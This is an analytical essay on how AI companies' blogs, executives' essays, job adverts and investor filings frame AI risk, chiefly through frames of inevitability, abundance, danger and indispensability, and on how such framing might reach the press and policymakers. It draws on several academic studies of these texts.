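# Corporate content marketing as a driver of public narratives about AI risk

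## What corporate content marketing is and how it could reach policymakers

Corporate content marketing is material that a company publishes to inform, persuade or attract people without directly asking them to buy anything. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) publish a lot of it, including blog posts, safety reports and essays by their chief executives. Much of it describes what advanced AI will be, how soon it will come, what could go wrong and who should manage it. People who study these texts disagree about how much they shape what the press, the public and governments think about AI risk.

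One example is "The Intelligence Age", an essay of about a thousand words that Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published on his personal website on 23 September 2024. Barkett (2026) points out in *The Compulsory Imaginary* that the essay did not announce a product or disclose a technical finding. Altman wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, might arrive in "a few thousand days" and that massive prosperity would follow. He added that without enough chips and energy, AI would become a scarce resource that people fight wars over.

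For an essay like that to change a law, reporters would have to pick it up or officials would have to read it themselves. Somebody would have to believe it, or at least find it useful. Then a person with the power to write rules would have to act differently because of it.

### Content marketing and its neighbours

The marketing trade uses the term more narrowly. *Where Content Marketing Fits in Your Marketing Plan* (Pulizzi, 2014) defines content marketing as a planned, continuing supply of useful material for a clearly defined audience, with "profitable customer action" as the goal. Pulizzi excludes one-off pieces, so a single essay by Altman would hardly qualify, though it comes closer to meeting his requirement that the material inform rather than pitch. The broader definition suits AI companies because they also write for people who may never be ordinary customers, such as engineers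 they hope to hire, investors and officials.

OpenAI has promoted the idea of an "Intelligence Age" through both paid advertising and unpaid news coverage. The company post *Introducing the Intelligence Age* explains why OpenAI bought its first television advert, which aired during the 2025 Super Bowl, the final of the American football season. The advert ran from fire and the wheel through to ChatGPT, and the post tied it to "what Sam has called the Intelligence Age". OpenAI paid for the airtime, whereas news outlets reported the claims in Altman's essay without payment. Marketers call the channels that a firm controls, such as its blog or an executive's site, owned media. Coverage by independent outlets that the firm did not pay for is earned media.

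American law separates lobbying from publishing largely by how a message is delivered. The Lobbying Disclosure Act, whose terms the U.S. Senate's *Definitions* page reproduces, defines a lobbying contact as a communication to certain federal officials, on a client's behalf, about matters such as legislation, regulations or government contracts. It exempts speeches, articles and other material that reaches the public, as well as testimony to a congressional committee and replies to an official call for comments. So a request for faster grid connections is a lobbying contact when a company's employee emails it to a senator's aide, but not when the chief executive posts it online. Even a chief executive who talks privately to senators may not count as a lobbyist, because the definition excludes anyone who spends less than a fifth of their working time for the client on lobbying over three months.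 Lobbying records therefore omit most content marketing, even when it influences officials.

Research publications differ from content marketing in that they give methods and results that other people can check. In practice the two overlap. A safety report that a company releases with a new model usually contains test results, which are research, but it also shows customers and regulators that the company takes care, which is marketing. A legislator's aide may copy a paragraph of the report into a briefing note.

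OpenAI's policy paper of 6 April 2026, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, is probably also both marketing and a policy proposal. Its title uses a phrase of Altman's, and its proposals include a public wealth fund and faster expansion of the electricity grid, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, calls the paper marketing copy presented as policy. His best evidence is a section on helping workers start companies with AI, which gives government no stated role and reads to him as a product pitch. He seems right about that section, but the paper's call for higher capital gains taxes is harder to read as advertising.

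Besides policy papers, corporate content marketing takes several common forms. Company blogs carry everything from product notes to proposals for legislation. Executives' essays often appear on personal sites, which makes it a little unclear whether they represent the company's position. The technology news site VentureBeat took Altman's choice of his own website as a sign that he was giving his opinion, not the official company line. Companies only partly control interview quotes, because an editor decides which of the executive's words to print. Companies also publish safety reports and recruitment posts that explain to applicants why the work matters, and they run their own shows, usually podcasts or video series, for which they choose the guests and questions.

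### Agendas, subsidies and frames

Research on political communication offers four ideas about how such material might spread. The best known is agenda setting, the effect of news coverage on which issues people think important. McCombs and Shaw tested it in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), using data from Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. They asked 100 voters who had not firmly decided how to vote what the government should concentrate on, and compared the answers with the political content of nine newspapers, magazines and television news programmes. The emphasis the news gave to the main issues correlated with the emphasis voters gave them at 0.967, where 1 would be a perfect match.

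The correlation concerns which issues people think about, not what they conclude about them. If newspapers spent a month covering superintelligence, agenda-setting theory would predict that more people would name AI as an issue for government, though some of them might welcome superintelligence. *Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004) describes how the field later expanded from studying the prominence of issues to also studying the prominence of their attributes. For AI, that could mean asking whether coverage emphasizes lost jobs or human extinction.

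Agenda building is the process by which sources, including companies, influence what the news covers. Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a 2018 British study in which nearly 60 percent of news articles about AI were prompted by an industry product, initiative or announcement. Some of those announcements will have been newsworthy in themselves, so the figure is an upper limit on the share of coverage that companies gained through promotion.

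Reporters follow companies closely partly because it lowers their costs. In his 1982 book *Beyond Agenda Setting*, the communication scholar Oscar Gandy used the term information subsidy for ready-made material that lowers a reporter's or official's cost of producing a story or a position. Altman's essay was such a subsidy for the business magazine Fortune, which had a complete story from it the morning after it appeared, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'* (Morris, 2024). Morris converted the days into years (2,000 days is about five and a half years, 5,000 is nearly fourteen) and quoted only Altman.

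Officials also accept ready-made text from companies. In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House proposals for the government's planned AI Action Plan, with a note that officials could reuse the contents "without attribution". The White House had asked everyone who replied to include that wording, so the note reflects how the government gathers text more than it reflects OpenAI's strategy.

Entman (1993), in *Framing*, describes framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient, so as to promote a particular view of what the problem is, what causes it, who deserves praise or blame, and what should be done. He illustrates this with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the option with a certain outcome was described as "200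 people will be saved", 72 percent chose it, but 22 percent did when it was described as "400 people will die".

In AI, the claim that the world is short of chips and power is a frame in this sense. Anyone who accepts the shortage as the main problem is close to wanting governments to help build data centres and power stations, and may not ask whether the AI systems should be built. Entman warns that readers bring their own ideas to a text, so the presence of a frame does not guarantee that it influences them.

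### From a blog post to a rule

Put together, these ideas suggest a causal chain:

1. A firm publishes a message about AI.
2. Reporters repeat it, in whole or in part.
3. Audiences change their beliefs about what AI will do, how much it matters or who should be in charge of it.
4. Officials give the subject more attention, or a different kind of attention.
5. Rules change.

VentureBeat covered Altman's essay the day it came out. Siegler, in *An AI Call to Arms*, predicted that the sentence about a few thousand days would get all the attention, but he thought the real substance was a request, buried further down, for governments to help with infrastructure. Morris led with the timetable and left out the request, while VentureBeat mentioned it. News coverage can therefore omit the passage most relevant to legislation, and a researcher who counts stories about an essay could easily overstate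 how much of its policy content they conveyed.

The evidence on this one essay does not extend beyond the newsroom. Barkett, who studied the essay closely, says his method cannot establish whether its readers were persuaded. If each of the four transfers in the chain passed on half of the change that reached it, one sixteenth of the original change would reach the rules. The one-half figure is invented, and political influence is less evenly spread than this (a single committee chair who is persuaded by an essay could matter more than a million readers), but the calculation is a reason to expect small effects on laws even where the effects on news are large.

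Firms can also skip this chain by going straight to officials, as AI firms openly do. In July 2026, OpenAI's Altman was preparing to brief the Trump administration and members of Congress on forthcoming systems, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026). With its April paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI offered research grants of up to $100,000, up to $1 million in credits for its software, and discussions at a new OpenAI venue in Washington.

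Sometimes one document reaches policymakers by both routes. In an October 2025 filing, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, asked the government to encourage companies to work with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation by offering them protection from liability, for instance by overriding state laws. Axios (2025) reported on the filing. Officials also read the news, so coverage can reach them without changing public opinion. A poll showing no change in public beliefs would therefore not rule out corporate influence on policy.

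### Other explanations for the same pattern

If a researcher found that legislators talk more about superintelligence in the months after companies write more about it, this could have happened in three ways without the companies causing it.

The same events might drive both company content and public discussion of AI. OpenAI had released a new model, o1, shortly before Altman's essay, and talk about AI would probably have risen that autumn even if he had written nothing. McCombs and Shaw faced the same objection, that voters and the news might both be responding to the campaign. They conceded that their correlations did not prove agenda setting, but answered that few voters could follow a presidential campaign except through the media.

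That answer applies only partly to AI. According to OpenAI, more than 300 million people had used ChatGPT by early 2025, and they could form a view of it without a newspaper's help. But nobody has direct experience of superintelligence. People still depend on what others tell them about the more distant risks, so the answer still largely applies there.

Firms' content might respond to the news or to officials. Siegler's best guess was that Altman wanted "The Intelligence Age" out before the United Nations General Assembly opened its general debate. If so, the essay followed governments' attention. OpenAI's submission to the White House opens with a line from an executive order by President Trump and then quotes a speech by Vice President Vance. If similar phrases appeared later in the government's plan, they might have come from the government itself.

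Officials might also have acted the same way without the company's input. The White House was already preparing its plan when it asked for comments, and was already committed to American dominance in AI. Even if the finished plan had contained everything on OpenAI's list, much of it might have been there without OpenAI. Dates help to test whether firms are just following the news, since a cause has to come before its effect. They help much less here, because the researcher has to estimate what the same officials would have done if the company had kept quiet.

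### Attention, action and frame

Policy attention is the time and words that legislators and officials give an issue. Policy action is the laws and rules they adopt, and much attention leads to no action. In September 2026, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that these would include independent assessment and evaluation of models before release. If the request led to a hearing but not to a statute or binding rule, that would be attention without action.

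A firm's public statements are an unreliable guide to what it will support when a vote comes. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on advanced AI, but the governor vetoed it. Salvaggio notes that OpenAI opposed the bill even though it resembled what Altman had called for in testimony to Congress. He allows that the company may have objected to a state, rather than the federal government, making such rules.

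Policymakers' attention to AI can also stay the same while the way they frame it changes. Britain hosted the first of the international AI summits in November 2023 and called it the AI Safety Summit. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vance told the delegates, "I'm not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety", and said he had come to talk about opportunity (transcript in Roll Call, 2025). A researcher who counted speeches about AI would record high attention at both summits, but would have to read the speeches to notice that the subject had changed.

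## Frames found in company blogs and executives' essays

In four recent academic studies, researchers have tried to identify the frames in AI companies' writing, a necessary first step in tracing a frame from a company blog to a minister's speech. The studies rely mostly on the researchers' own interpretation and differ considerably in which texts they cover.

### The studies and their material

Barkett's corpus is the smallest, with two essays. One is Altman's "The Intelligence Age". The other, about ten times as long, is "Machines of Loving Grace", which Dario Amodei published on his own website in October 2024. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Barkett wanted texts of the same type, written around the same time, by the heads of rival firms with different cultures. The firms have commercial reasons to sound different, so he takes whatever the essays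 share as a sign of the position both firms are in. His method is critical discourse analysis, the study of how a text's wording and omissions relate to its author's standing.

*The Power of Inevitability* (Nieborg, Karppi and boyd, 2025) analyses 44 texts by and about OpenAI, including the company's blog posts and statements, magazine features, podcast interviews and leaked emails. It concludes that OpenAI's leaders want to present the company as both the creator and the gatekeeper of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. This framing is harder to attribute to OpenAI because the sources are mixed, and a magazine feature reflects a journalist's choices as well as an executive's. The short conference paper also gives no coding procedure. One phrase it relies on, "optimal path", comes from a 2015 Vanity Fair article, and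 the paper interprets it as a route to power without arguing for that reading.

*Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026) covers a broader collection of material: the websites of six chatbots, the public statements of 17 prominent tech figures, and 86 New York Times articles from November 2022 to August 2024. Bareis sorted the rhetorical devices into four building blocks of hype: chatbots as founts of knowledge, panic over their uncanny behaviour, a battle among tech giants, and talk of apocalypse or salvation. The battle framing came more from the newspaper than from the chief executives. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google's parent company, told the Times that he sometimes worried when people used the word "race". The 17 figures include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, so the study does not separate warnings by firms from warnings by people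 outside them.

Stanusch and Rogers (2026), in *How AI is imagined by industry during the Sam Altman controversy*, collected about 1,900 LinkedIn posts and 1,700 posts on X from the period in November 2023 when OpenAI fired Altman and rehired him within five days. They mapped which posts clustered together, then closely read a small selection, including the 50 LinkedIn posts mentioning Altman that drew the most engagement. They report three dominant visions. One centres on the distant threat or promise of superhuman AI, another combines calls for regulation with doubt that governments can manage it, and the third treats Altman as a hero.

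Stanusch and Rogers say the industry handles criticism in two ways. In "premediation", people shift attention to future problems as though they were already here. In "preclusion", they admit a problem exists but present the industry as best placed to solve it. Most of the posts in the study come from individual users, though, and the X accounts belonged to staff of many kinds of organisation, including charities and government bodies. The study is therefore better evidence of what people in and around the industry repeat than of what companies write.

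### Sociotechnical imaginaries and Barkett's four moves

Barkett, like Stanusch and Rogers, builds on the concept of sociotechnical imaginaries, which the scholars Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim define as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people believe science and technology can bring about. Jasanoff and Kim developed the concept by comparing countries, including South Korea, whose government tied national development to nuclear energy. Unlike a forecast, an imaginary includes a view of how people ought to live. Once it is established, people tend to forget that there were other options.

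Barkett argues that companies, like governments, can produce an imaginary, or collectively held vision, because a chief executive's essay to humanity serves the same purpose as a national science plan. He worries that voters cannot remove OpenAI or Anthropic as they can a government whose vision they dislike. He accepts that two essays cannot show that a vision is collectively held, so he calls the companies' vision an imaginary in formation. He finds the same four rhetorical moves in both essays.

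Barkett considers self-exemption the most revealing frame: an author criticizes grand prophecy and then engages in it. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei says he usually avoids talking about AI's benefits, partly because he dislikes hearing other leaders describe the future "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". He then predicts that AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years. Barkett thinks the opening makes the predictions more believable, because Amodei seems to have already seen through the hype.

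Barkett's evidence of self-exemption in Altman's essay is much weaker. He cites a sentence in which Altman concedes that the coming age "will not be an entirely positive story" but does not distance himself from anyone else's hype. That sentence fits what Barkett calls qualified acknowledgment, so the case for self-exemption as a shared feature rests on Amodei alone.

Another frame, which Barkett calls teleological naturalization, presents the results of particular decisions as the natural course of history. Altman places the Intelligence Age next in a sequence after the Stone Age, the Agricultural Age and the Industrial Age. He sums up the research as "deep learning worked", which leaves out the investors who funded it and the rival approaches that lost. Amodei applies the frame to politics, writing that simple moral intuitions lead towards democracy and the rule of law, and that "this is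 where humanity was already headed".

Barkett's discussion of inevitability leaves out the most direct statement of it in either essay. Amodei writes in his opening that the basic development of AI "seems inevitable (unless the risks derail everything)" and that market forces drive it. The sentence supports Barkett, though the parenthesis counts slightly against him, since Amodei allows that the risks could stop the process.

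Qualified acknowledgment is a frame in which a writer admits a problem and then makes it part of an optimistic story. Altman grants that jobs will change, but says "I have no fear that we'll run out of things to do" and adds that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter. Barkett finds the same pattern in Amodei's list of five limits on what intelligence can achieve: the speed of the physical world, the supply of data, the complexity of nature, human institutions and the laws of physics. Barkett thinks the list mainly serves to make Amodei's predictions look calculated. Yet Amodei also uses it to narrow his claim, rejecting the idea that superhuman AI would transform the world within days on the grounds that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust".

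What Barkett calls implicit indispensability depends on what the executives leave out. Neither mentions competitors, revenue or investors. Barkett argues that they make their firms seem necessary in other ways, such as using a "we" that shifts between humanity and the company, or describing a future that nobody else appears able to build. He writes that Anthropic's name occurs only twice in Amodei's essay, but it occurs three times in the main text and again in the acknowledgements. The miscount is small, but it concerns the omission his argument rests on. He also misquotes Amodei, writing "quasi-religious" where Amodei wrote "essentially religious".

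### Four frames and how they combine

Frames are the claims a reader might take away from an essay, whereas Barkett's moves describe how the author builds it. Four frames recur in company writing about advanced AI. The inevitability frame is the claim that advanced AI will arrive whatever society chooses. The abundance frame is the claim that advanced AI will bring very large and widely shared benefits. The danger frame is the claim, made by the firms that build AI, that it could cause catastrophe. The indispensability frame is the suggestion that a good outcome depends on a particular firm, or a few firms, leading development.

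In its launch announcement of December 2015, OpenAI used the danger frame when it said it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, quotes the announcement and argues that such talk helps AI companies because readers come to see their products as immensely powerful. The institute also criticizes the inevitability frame, arguing that governments have an excuse to do nothing if people think another company will build AGI whenever one holds back.

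The frames are most persuasive in combination. Nieborg and colleagues quote a May 2023 post on governing superintelligence by Altman and two other OpenAI leaders. The three argue that superintelligence will come because its benefits are huge, it gets cheaper to build every year, and more and more groups are trying to build it. "Stopping it would require something like a global surveillance regime", they wrote, and even that might fail, so "we have to get it right". Readers who accept that AI is both dangerous and unstoppable will naturally want careful people to lead its development. Nieborg and colleagues call the rules that OpenAI then asks for "self-beneficial constraints".

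They may be right about who benefits, but the argument could still be sound. A reader can check whether costs are falling and how many firms are building large models, and a company that sincerely believed all of this would write the same paragraph. The passage is weakest on alternatives. The only way it mentions of stopping development is global surveillance, which is unattractive, and it mentions no options between that and carrying on.

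### Later essays, where some of the moves do not fit

Barkett compares two essays from 2024 and suggests extending the comparison to other companies. Three later texts show which parts of his scheme apply beyond those essays.

Altman's June 2025 blog post, "The Gentle Singularity" (Altman, 2025), uses the inevitability and abundance frames from the start. He describes technological progress as "one smooth curve" and predicts that intelligence and energy will become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. His discussion of jobs is a clear example of qualified acknowledgment. He says that whole classes of work will disappear, but that "the world will be getting so much richer so quickly" that new policies will become possible.

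The other two moves, criticizing others' hype and letting "we" shift unnoticed from humanity to the firm, are hard to find in Altman's essay. He admits only that his own forecast "may sound crazy". He writes that "the whole industry, not just OpenAI" is building a brain for the world, and a few lines later calls OpenAI "a superintelligence research company". He also wants the industry to solve the alignment problem (getting AI systems to act on what people want over the long term) and then make superintelligence cheap and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". That could be a sincere wish to spread power, but it also describes a mass-market product.

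In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi objected that Altman's essay tries to convince readers that everything will be fine, when by default it will not be. Zvi thinks the essay underplays the danger, whereas the AI Now Institute thinks that talk of danger promotes the industry.

Seven weeks later Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, posted an open letter, *Personal Superintelligence* (2025). He wrote that the rest of the decade would probably decide whether superintelligence becomes a tool for individuals or "a force focused on replacing large swaths of society". SiliconANGLE's *Zuckerberg outlines Meta’s vision for AI superintelligence* (2025) quotes his claim that developing it is "now in sight". Like Amodei, he seems to treat its arrival as more or less settled and the outcome as open. He also uses the abundance frame, but in the passage quoted in Jackson's *Mark Zuckerberg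 Says Superintelligence is ‘Now in Sight’* (2025), he treats general abundance as less important than what the technology will mean for each person.

Zuckerberg says little about danger. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, highlighted his remark that Meta would need to be careful about which systems it released for anyone to use and modify. She took it as a hint that the company might retreat from open release. If she is right, his remark about risk also prepared readers for a commercial decision, which is the sort of use that the AI Now Institute suspects. It might equally have been a sensible precaution.

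Zuckerberg presents Meta as indispensable quite openly, so implicit indispensability does not fit here. He names Meta, mentions its products and the billions of people who use them, and says the company has what it takes to build the infrastructure. He goes further in a later, much longer letter, which the marketing news site PPC Land counted at 6,542 words. PPC Land quoted the letter's claim that most other labs build AI for companies, governments and other institutions. If those labs lead, Zuckerberg wrote, "the balance of power will favor larger institutions over individuals". He did not name any rival, and he never mentioned advertising, which earns Meta most of its money. Barkett's reading therefore fits his silence about commercial interests better than it fits the way he describes Meta's importance.

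The table sets passages that fit each frame beside passages that cut against it.

| Frame | Fits the frame | Cuts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Inevitability | Altman, June 2025: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" | Amodei: development seems inevitable "unless the risks derail everything" |
| Abundance | Altman, June 2025: "Intelligence too cheap to meter is well within grasp" | Amodei, on rapid growth in poor countries: "a dream scenario, not what happens by default" |
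| Danger | Altman, February 2023, quoted by Bareis: "the most important—and hopeful, and scary—project in human history" | Altman, June 2025: AI so far is "much less weird than it seems like it should be" |
| Indispensability | Zuckerberg: "We have the resources and the expertise" | Amodei: it is "dangerous to view companies as unilaterally shaping the world" |

Altman appears on both sides of the danger row because his tone changed between 2023 and 2025. A description of "the OpenAI frame" based on one year's texts is therefore likely to be out of date the next year.

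None of the four studies covers Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology", published in January 2026, which would be the most useful essay to add. It is about the risks of powerful AI, so it can hardly mention danger only as a passing concession. If qualified acknowledgment appears there, it would have to take a different form.

### From AGI to superintelligence

The frames stayed fairly stable, but their central term changed. According to the AI Now Institute, which draws on a report by the journalist Brian Merchant, the term AGI dates from 1997. It was meant to contrast with expert systems, the rule-based programs that then dominated the field and worked only on narrow tasks. Interest revived in the 2010s, when OpenAI and others took up the term, and it later became central to their marketing.

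The emphasis on Altman's blog moved quickly between AGI and superintelligence in 2025. In "Reflections", from January, he wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI" and was beginning to aim beyond that, at superintelligence. The next month, in "Three Observations", he used "AGI" about a dozen times and "superintelligence" not at all. In "The Gentle Singularity", in June, he used "AGI" once and "superintelligence" five times. Lockwood, who collects executives' forecasts on a personal website, records that Altman also called AGI "not a super-useful term" that year.

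Lockwood takes this as a sign that talk of superintelligence had cooled considerably by 2025. That seems wrong for Altman and Zuckerberg, who each built a major text around it that summer. Instead, the older term became less common. OpenAI had already written about superintelligence in its governance post of May 2023.

There are several possible explanations for the move from "AGI" to a grander word. The AI Now Institute describes AGI as an "ever-shifting goalpost" that sustains investment in computing infrastructure, and the move would fit that account. Altman may also have believed that AGI was nearly done, as he said in January. Another possible reason is legal. The institute cites a report that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defined AGI by reference to $100 billion in profits, and Altman added a footnote to "Three Observations" saying that his use of the term there did not alter the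 definitions in that relationship. Needing such disclaimers would be a reason to choose another word. The texts do not show which explanation is right, and more than one may be.

Amodei wrote in 2024 that AGI was an imprecise term with "a lot of sci-fi baggage and hype", and used "powerful AI" instead. He defined this as, among other things, a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies. Readers can check a real system against that list more easily than against the word "superintelligence". Barkett nevertheless describes both essays as being about AGI.

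By July 2026 Altman had also begun looking past superintelligence. He said he was thinking about "what is the next thing" for the first time in more than a decade, according to Fortune (2026), which also noted fresh attention to the word "singularity". The futurist Ray Kurzweil helped popularize that term in a 2005 book, in which he predicted that humans and computers would essentially merge around 2045.

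Altman's change of wording can mislead anyone who measures company messages by searching for keywords. A search for "AGI" on his blog would suggest that his interest collapsed between February and June 2025, although his claims were getting bolder.

### Could a reading of this kind come out negative?

Barkett acknowledges that his method does not show whether readers were persuaded. A harder problem is whether it could have led him to report that an essay lacked the structure he was looking for.

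He writes that an acknowledgment is more than decoration if it narrows the claims that follow, introduces real alternatives or still holds in the rest of the essay. He thinks Amodei's opening disclaimers do none of these things. This seems fair for the disclaimer about grandiosity, since the predictions that follow are enormous.

Barkett's criticism seems less fair to the essay as a whole, because Amodei becomes less confident as it goes on. He is confident about biology, "hopeful, though not confident" that AI will bring unprecedented growth to the developing world, and unpersuaded that it favours peace. "I see no strong reason to believe AI will preferentially or structurally advance democracy", he writes, and he calls the triumph of liberal democracy "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely". Barkett quotes the phrase "eternal 1991", Amodei's label for a world in which democracies keep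 the upper hand, and says that Amodei expects AGI to secure this permanently. In the essay, it is an optimistic scenario that depends on a coalition of democracies controlling the most powerful AI and making "extraordinarily wise decisions". Barkett could rightly reply that the final pages, which discuss where humanity was already headed, return to the confident tone. But an essay that contains both tones does not fail his test as clearly as he suggests.

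The other moves have no test of this kind. Barkett sees implicit indispensability when an author leaves the company out, but a critic can also call it indispensability when the author mentions the company, as Zuckerberg did. Similarly, an author who admits no risks counts as promoting the product, while one who admits them counts as absorbing the criticism. Bareis's study has the same problem more severely, because it defines hype as promotion of something "opportunistically exaggerated and implausible". Classifying an executive's warning as hype therefore rules out its sincerity by definition, and people who think some of these warnings are sincere lose the argument before anyone looks at the evidence.

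Barkett limits his claim to firms with a particular combination of features, including a strong public emphasis on safety and a position at the technical frontier. He says no firm besides his two positive cases has this combination, and calls the lack of a negative case "itself informative". That description is generous, because he has nothing to compare the two cases with.

The two cases are not very independent either. Amodei and Anthropic's other founders came from OpenAI, and "Machines of Loving Grace" appeared a few weeks after "The Intelligence Age". Barkett acknowledges in his methods section that imitation or shared market pressures may explain part of the resemblance, but he writes in his conclusion that the two companies arrived at the same structure "independently". Shared history seems at least as good an explanation as his preferred one, that the firms' position compels their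 leaders to write this way.

A better test would include texts that might lack the frames, such as some posts on Altman's own blog. In April 2022 he announced DALL·E 2, an image generator, and ended his list of observations by writing that "it's easy to imagine the downsides". The worry came after the benefits, the reverse of the order in "The Intelligence Age". He also wrote that predictions about AI are very difficult, noting that experts had expected machines to take over physical work before creative work. When he introduced the video app Sora 2 in September 2025, he said that after six months, most users should feel that it had improved their lives. If not, OpenAI would make significant changes, and if those failed, it "would discontinue offering the service".

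The Sora sentence easily passes Barkett's test because it names a result that would lead the company to stop. An executive can therefore write such a sentence within the genre, which makes its absence from "The Gentle Singularity" informative. However, withdrawing a video app would hurt OpenAI much less than halting work on its most advanced models.

Texts without the inevitability frame also exist outside the companies. Stanusch and Rogers group some posts on X under the name "Governing urgency". The users who wrote them wanted governments to restrain the companies and distrusted the industry's promises to regulate itself. In these posts, the future of AI depends on choices that people can still change. Among company texts, Amodei's "We Must Pace the Frontier", from autumn 2026, may be an exception, since he argues for slowing development.

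A researcher could test the inevitability reading by removing the authors' names from such texts, mixing company essays with critics' essays and older posts, and asking two people to independently mark every sentence that states a condition for slowing or stopping. If they marked as many in the executives' essays as in the critics', that would count against the reading. None of the four studies describes such a check. Even a well-run one would not show whether the executives mean what they write, which is partly why researchers also look at the same firms' recruitment posts.

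## What the same firms tell recruits and investors, and whether they mean it

Recruits and investors can check a company's claims in ways that newspaper readers cannot. An engineer learns within weeks of joining what the company works on, and a shareholder can sue if it misleads them. If a firm's warnings about AI were insincere, one might therefore expect them to be weaker or less common in its recruiting and investor materials. This test is weak, because a warning can also attract recruits or protect a company in court, but it adds evidence that the company's essays alone do not provide.

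### Job adverts that tell the public about superintelligence

In July 2023 OpenAI published *Introducing Superalignment*, a post in which Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who worked on alignment, announced a new team and invited applications. Before listing the jobs at the end, they wrote that superintelligence could arrive within the decade, that it could lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction", and that nobody yet knew how to control it. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured to date and set a target of four years.

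The post makes sense as recruitment, because Sutskever and Leike wanted machine-learning researchers who had never worked on alignment and needed a reason to switch. But anyone could read it, and the technology press reported it as news. Readers with no interest in a job would have come away with a date, a danger and the impression that OpenAI was taking charge of the problem. Sutskever and Leike said the world would also need new institutions, so they were not claiming the whole task for OpenAI, but they did not raise the option of not building superintelligence.

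Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike publicly complained that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", and Fortune reported, from unnamed sources, that the team never received the computing power. Leike at least seems to have meant what he wrote. But OpenAI's commitment turned out to be weaker than the post made it sound, so people can write sincerely about their company and still mislead readers.

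In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a Head of Preparedness, at $555,000 a year plus equity. The advert was for a single job, but news outlets in several countries reported it. Altman promoted it on X, where he wrote that models were improving quickly and beginning to find critical security flaws, and that 2025 had given a preview of their effects on mental health. He also warned applicants that the job would be stressful.

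These dangers are nearer and more specific than those in the 2023 post. OpenAI could hardly have advertised the job without mentioning any dangers, since the job is to prepare for them. Still, in the advert OpenAI told the public that the risks were growing along with the models and that somebody at the company would handle them.

Mechanize, a start-up founded in 2025 to automate work, appeals to inevitability instead. *The future of AI is already written* (2025), an essay by its founders, argues that someone will build AI agents that replace workers entirely, because such agents will be far more useful than tools that only assist. It claims that people can choose only whether to speed this up or wait for others to do it. This argument is convenient for job applicants with moral doubts, because it implies that turning down the job would change little except who gets paid. It is also hard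 to reconcile with the indispensability frame, since a company cannot easily claim to be indispensable if others would produce the same outcome without it.

Ordinary job adverts use milder versions of these frames. Whether the job is in research or sales, OpenAI's adverts have for years included a standard paragraph about making sure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone. Anthropic's have a similar paragraph about building reliable and steerable AI.

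Nobody seems to have coded such adverts systematically. Of the four studies of company writing, Stanusch and Rogers came closest by collecting LinkedIn posts, but they did not treat job adverts as a separate type. Adverts would be well suited to coding because companies in every industry publish many of them in a similar format. A researcher could compare adverts for safety and sales jobs at the same firm. Talk of catastrophe only in the safety adverts would probably just describe the work, but in the sales adverts it would look more like branding. Companies take adverts down once they fill a post, so the researcher would need archived copies.

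### What listed companies tell their shareholders

Every listed American company must file an annual report, called the 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. One section lists the most significant risks to the business. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, explain that a false or incomplete report can lead to SEC enforcement, lawsuits or even criminal charges. They searched more than 30,000 of these reports, from over 7,000 companies, for words such as "machine learning" and "chatbot". The share of companies whose risk section mentioned AI rose from 4 percent for 2020 to 43 percent for 2024.

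The researchers hand-coded 444 sentences from the 2024 reports of 50 firms, including the ten largest American technology companies, to learn what worried them. Legal risks took up an average of 11 sentences per report and competitive risks 8. Harms to society, such as fraud, cyberattacks and biased systems, took up 5. No company in the sample mentioned people losing work to AI or disclosed a risk from dangerous capabilities, meaning AI that could help to cause mass harm through, for example, deception or weapons development.

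Alphabet, Google's parent company, was among the ten. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, had signed a public statement in May 2023 saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The form covers risks to the company and its shares, and lawyers may see little use in listing extinction because there would be no stock market afterward. The gap between the form and the statement therefore may not show that the signatories were insincere. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also suggest that fear of liability discourages firms from admitting the limits of their own systems. They found that the big technology companies often attributed harms to other people, such as customers who misuse a model.

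In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) looked beyond the legal filings. They gathered 539 public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value and from 100 drawn at random from the next 900. A language model coded each passage against a list of 24 AI risks, and people checked the results. Saeri and colleagues estimate that 62 percent of the largest 1,000 companies did not publicly acknowledge any of the 24 risks (95 percent confidence interval, 54 to 70 percent).

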